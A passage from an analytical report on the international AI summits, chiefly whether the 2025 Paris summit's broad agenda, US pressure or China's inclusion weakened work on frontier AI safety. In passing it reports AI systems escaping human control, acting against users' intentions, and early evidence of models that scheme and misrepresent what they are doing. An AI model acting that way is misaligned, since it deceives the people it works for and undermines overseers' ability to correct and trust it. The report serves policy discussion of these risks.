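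| Poorer countries | Help with capacity-building | Affordable access to AI, and training |
| Open AI | A focus on open models | Open-source applications "where appropriate" |
| Energy | An observatory with the International Energy Agency | Energy-efficient systems and voluntary principles |

The New Delhi declaration, which India's government produced a year after the Paris summit, does not contain the words "inclusive" or "sustainable", both of which are in the title of the Paris statement. It refers instead to respect for "national sovereignty" and to "industry-led voluntary measures", and uses the word "voluntary" ten times. The declaration is less demanding than Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi was in Paris, where, The Wire reports, he called for "governance and standards" to manage AI's risks.

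India had settled this wording in advance. A draft dated 10 February in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is almost identical to the final version. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) says the text came out a day later than expected, but the delay does not seem to have changed its substance. No source shows that India removed the Paris language to win over Washington, although the result is consistent with that.

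Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) concludes that the United States may support voluntary, non-binding cooperation while still opposing formal global governance. The Paris statement was also non-binding, so its vocabulary and its support for UN bodies were probably the greater obstacles to a US signature. China's presence was not an obstacle, since the United States endorsed the New Delhi text alongside China, Russia and Iran.

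Britain's change of position is harder to explain, because the New Delhi declaration it endorsed is no clearer than the Paris statement on global governance and barely touches on national security. This makes Britain's stated reasons for refusing in Paris less convincing and gives some support to Tennison's suspicion that it was following Washington.

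## Did the summit's breadth weaken its work on safety?

Critics of the Paris summit often claim that safety received less attention than at Bletchley and Seoul, that the wide range of subjects and countries caused this, and that inviting China made it worse. There is good evidence that attention to safety fell. The evidence that breadth was the cause is mixed, and there is very little evidence that inviting China made it worse.

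### The leaked draft

About a week before the summit, Transformer, a publication on AI policy, obtained a draft of the Paris statement dated 30 January 2025. Its article *Leaked* contains the full draft and the first reactions to it. Herbie Bradley, formerly of the UK AI Safety Institute, found nothing concrete in the draft about technical research or government testing of AI systems. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, called it "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". Another expert, who asked not to be named, wanted governments to start preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work, because companies might be able to build it within a few years.

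These complaints had no visible effect. According to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, the final statement was identical to the leak. A copy of the Élysée text that EU officials sent to member states on 7 February differs in one sentence, about mapping existing work on governance, but its safety paragraph is the same word for word.

Miotti exaggerated slightly, since the statement contains a short paragraph on safety. But the signatories did not propose the shared risk thresholds planned at Seoul or set a new date for them.

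### Safety outside the main programme

The *International AI Safety Report* had a stronger claim to a place on the main stage than any other document. Governments had commissioned it at Bletchley, with France among its supporters, and it appeared shortly before the Paris summit. In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, Wildeford (2025) summarises its 298 pages. The report found that future progress in AI could be anything from slow to extremely rapid. It also found evidence of emerging risks, including help with hacking or biological attacks and systems that escape human control. Methods of managing these risks, it found, were still immature but could be improved.

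In Paris, the organisers left discussion of the report to a side event. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher, describes the venue as a "back room" in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. The Paris statement does not mention the report either, as the New Zealand computer scientist Knott points out in *What happened at the Paris AI Summit*, an account of the week.

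The companies' safety frameworks also received little attention, although many companies had kept their promise to publish one. *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, Zvi's highly critical review of the event, covers several of them. Microsoft set its high-risk threshold at a model that could do several days' worth of general human work by itself, or most coding at an expert's level, and would not release such a model without adequate safeguards. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft naming the tests it would use, and admitted that its plans for loss of control were incomplete.

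The summit was an obvious place to compare these documents and question the companies about them. But CSIS found that the companies used the stage to show new products and that none presented its framework. Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet say in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* that the programme included no follow-up to the Seoul promises. Wildeford notes that Mistral had promised a framework at Seoul and had not published one, so the omission also spared the hosts some embarrassment.

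Researchers did discuss safety elsewhere in Paris. Some of the roughly 100 side events, held over about ten days, dealt with loss of human control, and organisations hastily arranged sessions in hotels on security threats and company frameworks. In Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025), policy fellow Riana Pfefferkorn says the safety research at these events was becoming deeper and more varied, and included serious work on present-day harms. Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim that discussion of risk was "excised" is therefore more accurate for the official programme than for the week as a whole.

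The side events had little influence on the leaders, though. In Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025), OpenAI executives said that government leaders in private meetings were more interested in getting data centres built than in safety. OpenAI had a commercial interest in that message, but their account matches what many leaders said in public. Rebecca Finlay, head of the non-profit Partnership on AI, was more positive, telling Axios that the right people were having the right conversations, even if the official results did not show tangible progress.

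### What the critics wanted

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, called the failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", Transformer reported. He also rejected the choice many speakers seemed to offer between safety and growth, saying, "You cannot have innovation without safety."

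The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from AI, asked countries not to sign the statement, which it considered vague and unambitious. Its leader, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, said the text ignored the consensus reached at Bletchley about AI systems smarter than humans. He told Davies, in *'Devoid of any meaning'*, a Euronews report, that this weakness had led countries not to sign. His explanation matches Britain's stated reason for not signing but not the reported American ones.

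Tegmark set out his wider argument at a conference just before the summit. He said that people can have most of the benefits they want from AI, such as better healthcare, without AGI, and that nobody knows how to control AGI. He concluded that the United States and China each had a selfish reason to regulate it, because neither would gain from winning a race to build something it could not control. The argument depends on AGI being both close and uncontrollable, and many leaders in Paris did not appear to believe this.

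Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". In his statement, published by Anthropic, he wanted the next summit to concentrate on three matters:

- Democracies should stay ahead in AI, so that authoritarian countries cannot use it to gain military dominance. This included more attention to the supply of chips and the machines that make them.
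- Governments should address security risks, from AI-assisted weapons to systems that act against their users' intentions. They should make companies be open about their safety plans and help outside evaluators test models.
- Governments should measure the economic effects of AI and prepare policies to share its benefits.

Only the second of these is about lost focus on safety. A summit devoted entirely to frontier risks, with China taking part, would have satisfied much of Russell's and Tegmark's criticism but done nothing to keep democracies ahead. The two aims can conflict. Fu Ying complained in Paris that American efforts to block China's technology were damaging cooperation on safety, and tighter chip controls would probably add to that complaint. Anthropic also competes with Chinese developers, so it had a commercial interest in the democratic lead that Amodei wanted.

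### The case for a broader agenda

Bouverot argued for a broader conversation partly on scientific grounds. She said before the summit that there was "no evidence" of the more extreme risks, and that she wanted to work from whatever scientific consensus existed. This was a reasonable standard for a summit with many subjects, but the organisers gave little room to the *International AI Safety Report*, the closest thing to a statement of that consensus. Campos and Touzet noted that the event sidelined the report's scientists while banners in the main hall promoted "Science, not Science Fiction".

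Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *Expert Comment*, a response from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, welcomed the summit's move away from talk of existential threats and towards human rights, sustainability and the future of work. They think that making AI good for workers requires competition law, strong labour protections and public incentives, and that governments will not achieve this if they treat all regulation as a matter of safety. They also shared Vance's suspicion of large companies that ask for safety rules. But they too thought the summit had missed an opportunity, because the leading democracies failed to agree on an approach to regulation.

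MacCarthy's Tech Policy Press article *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* (2025) makes the most direct case against the old agenda. He argues that governments adopted the vague term "AI safety" partly to placate people who feared human extinction, and that the Seoul summit then excluded almost every other concern. In his view, this distracted from real risks that developers must manage in the models themselves, including chemical and biological weapons made by non-experts, disinformation, powerful cyberattacks and bias.

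But this argument is a poor defence of what happened in Paris. The Paris signatories dropped the thresholds planned at Seoul, which covered biological and chemical weapons, along with the language about loss of control. The Paris statement also omits government testing of models, which MacCarthy strongly supports. He gives good reasons to separate weapons and cyberattacks from speculation about extinction, but France did not make that distinction.

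The change did not do much to address present harms either. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, told Davies that the statement did not deal adequately with real-world risks and harms. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said the statement included no tools to ensure that companies are "held accountable for harms", according to UKTN (2025). The main commitments on jobs and energy were to observe and study the effects. Much of the attention that safety lost seems to have gone to investment and adoption, and less of it to people AI was already harming.

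The broader agenda produced some useful work. Rob Reich, a Stanford scholar who attended, praised ROOST, a new project to build free, open-source safety tools for online services. Smaller companies could use these tools without the budgets of the largest ones, so the project combined access with safety. Nick Moës of The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, criticised the draft statement but called its energy observatory an "important step forward".

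### How much did breadth matter?

The simplest argument that breadth weakened the summit's work on safety came from CSIS, which said that agreement was harder to reach at a larger summit. Jessica Galissaire of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique told Davies that when so many countries draft a text, looking for the "smallest common denominator" often produces a weak statement or platitudes. She added that words such as "inclusive" mean little unless governments agree on what they mean.

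The summit's breadth probably explains some of the statement's vagueness, but it explains less well which subjects the drafters left out. They kept human rights, gender equality and support for UN bodies, all of which some governments could be expected to dislike, as well as environmental language that Washington opposed. Most of the countries that had accepted a warning about loss of control at Bletchley also signed in Paris. Some newcomers might have objected to repeating the warning, but there is no public sign that France tried to include it.

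The need for consensus does not explain the programme either. The French organisers could have given the report's authors an hour in the main hall, or put company executives on a panel about their safety frameworks, without the agreement of 100 signatories. The French had been playing down frontier risks since the commission's report almost a year earlier.

The summit's range of subjects may have hurt its work on safety more than the number of countries did. Writing for RUSI, Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the UN, the OECD and other bodies were already working on the wider social questions, and that Bletchley had been useful because it covered a subject they did not. He thinks combining extreme risks, growth and inclusion in one summit creates tension between the groups that care about each and leads to weak results on all three. He proposes a separate process for security risks, with technical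 experts and a focus on the most advanced models. Campos and Touzet mention a milder proposal from an Oxford report, which would split future summits into two tracks, one on frontier AI and another, with a larger group, on public benefit.

A two-track summit would cover many subjects and still reserve time for safety. France came fairly close to this, since one of its five themes included safety, but it did not give that theme the scientists, company reviews or thresholds that would have continued the earlier work. The summit's breadth therefore made safety easier to neglect but did not force France to neglect it.

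### Pressure from Washington

The United States reportedly also wanted to talk less about risk. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a Times report, published on the first day of the summit, that the United States had stipulated that the statement should not mention existential risk, the environmental effects of AI or the United Nations. A Times article from the following day, *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration*, says that American officials also pushed to remove the language about inclusive and sustainable AI.

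It is hard to tell how much American pressure changed the text. The draft of 30 January, ten days after Trump took office, already left out existential risk. The signatories kept the passages on the UN and the environment, so France was prepared to ignore at least two of the reported American demands and could have resisted on severe risks as well. The French and American governments probably agreed on leaving out those risks, though for different reasons, and an American veto would have made it difficult for France to restore the subject even if it had wanted to.

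Reich names three other influences: France's ambition to show that Europe could build AI as well as regulate it, the open-source movement, and the success of DeepSeek. Transformer adds Mistral's influence and notes that one of the company's co-founders, Cédric O, is a former French digital minister. His role makes it understandable to suspect that Mistral shaped the programme, but does not show that it did.

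### Was China's inclusion to blame?

The Bletchley summit is the best evidence against blaming China, because it concentrated on frontier risks even though Chinese officials attended and signed its declaration. The comparison is imperfect because the British kept China at some distance. Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden said it "might not be appropriate for China to join" certain sessions among like-minded countries, according to Fortune (2023). But Fortune also noted that several Chinese academics at Bletchley had signed a call for stricter measures against existential risk than those in the declaration.

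The Seoul summit offers some support for the view that breadth weakened the work on safety. Its ministers' statement on thresholds was the most specific of the governments' texts on severe risks, and China did not sign it, so detailed commitments may be easier to agree on without China. However, no known draft of the Paris statement contained such commitments that were later removed.

No public record shows what China asked for during the drafting. Neither the leaked draft nor the copy sent to EU governments gives any country's position. The objections reported in the press were American and British. PYMNTS, for example, reported a British government source's complaint about wording that Britain could not amend. China may have opposed stronger language in private, or been content with a text that required little of it. Chinese participants' public remarks do not suggest that they wanted to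 avoid discussing safety. According to Tsinghua CISS, Fu Ying said that Beijing favoured testing AI systems according to their level of risk, and that Chinese scientists broadly agreed with foreign colleagues about safety. According to Knott, the computer scientist Andrew Yao spoke seriously at CnAISDA's event about studying and reducing hazards.

The best-known safety campaigners did not blame the invitation to China either. In its advice before the summit, the Future of Life Institute recommended more dialogue between China and the United States on safety (Bello, 2024). Tegmark argued again for cooperation at the CnAISDA event. Ó hÉigeartaigh commended France and Britain for bringing both countries to their summits. Transformer criticised France for doing too little to help the two countries reach an agreement.

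Rivalry with China did affect the atmosphere. Vance left the official dinner on 10 February just before Zhang began to speak, according to Worldcrunch, while The Times reported that he walked out in protest at Chinese comments. DeepSeek's success had also persuaded many governments that they were in a race. But it would have done so whether or not Zhang came to Paris, and excluding China would not have changed French or American views on safety.

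### Later judgements

In a note to other EU governments (Council of the EU, *AI and follow-up of the AI Action Summit*, 2025), France called the summit a diplomatic and economic success. A similar assessment carried by eTrade for all, a partnership on digital trade and development, credits Paris with rebalancing the debate about risk but also describes a deliberate reduction in ambition. Some European officials told CSIS soon after the summit that they were considering calling for an end to the summits because this one had produced so few tangible results.

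Bouverot later argued that it was unrealistic to expect so many countries to all agree. The American Bazaar reports that she now prefers voluntary "coalitions of the willing", such as those launched in Paris, and thinks governments should first agree on how to measure and evaluate AI systems. This is closer to the critics' position than her earlier remarks were, since a smaller group could also work on testing frontier models.

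Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, attended all four AI summits. Asked in a podcast whether Paris had diluted the safety agenda or corrected it, he chose to "split the difference" and called the change "a predictable and reasonable direction" (Singh and Cuéllar, 2026, *From Bletchley Park to Delhi and What Comes Next*). He thought Europeans had grown tired of being known mainly as regulators, and that after two summits on risks and companies it was natural to ask what AI could do for health or education. He also saw the wider participation at New Delhi as necessary for a safety agenda that the rest of the world could join. But he thought governments and companies still took loss of control too lightly, and pointed to early evidence of models that scheme and misrepresent what they are doing.
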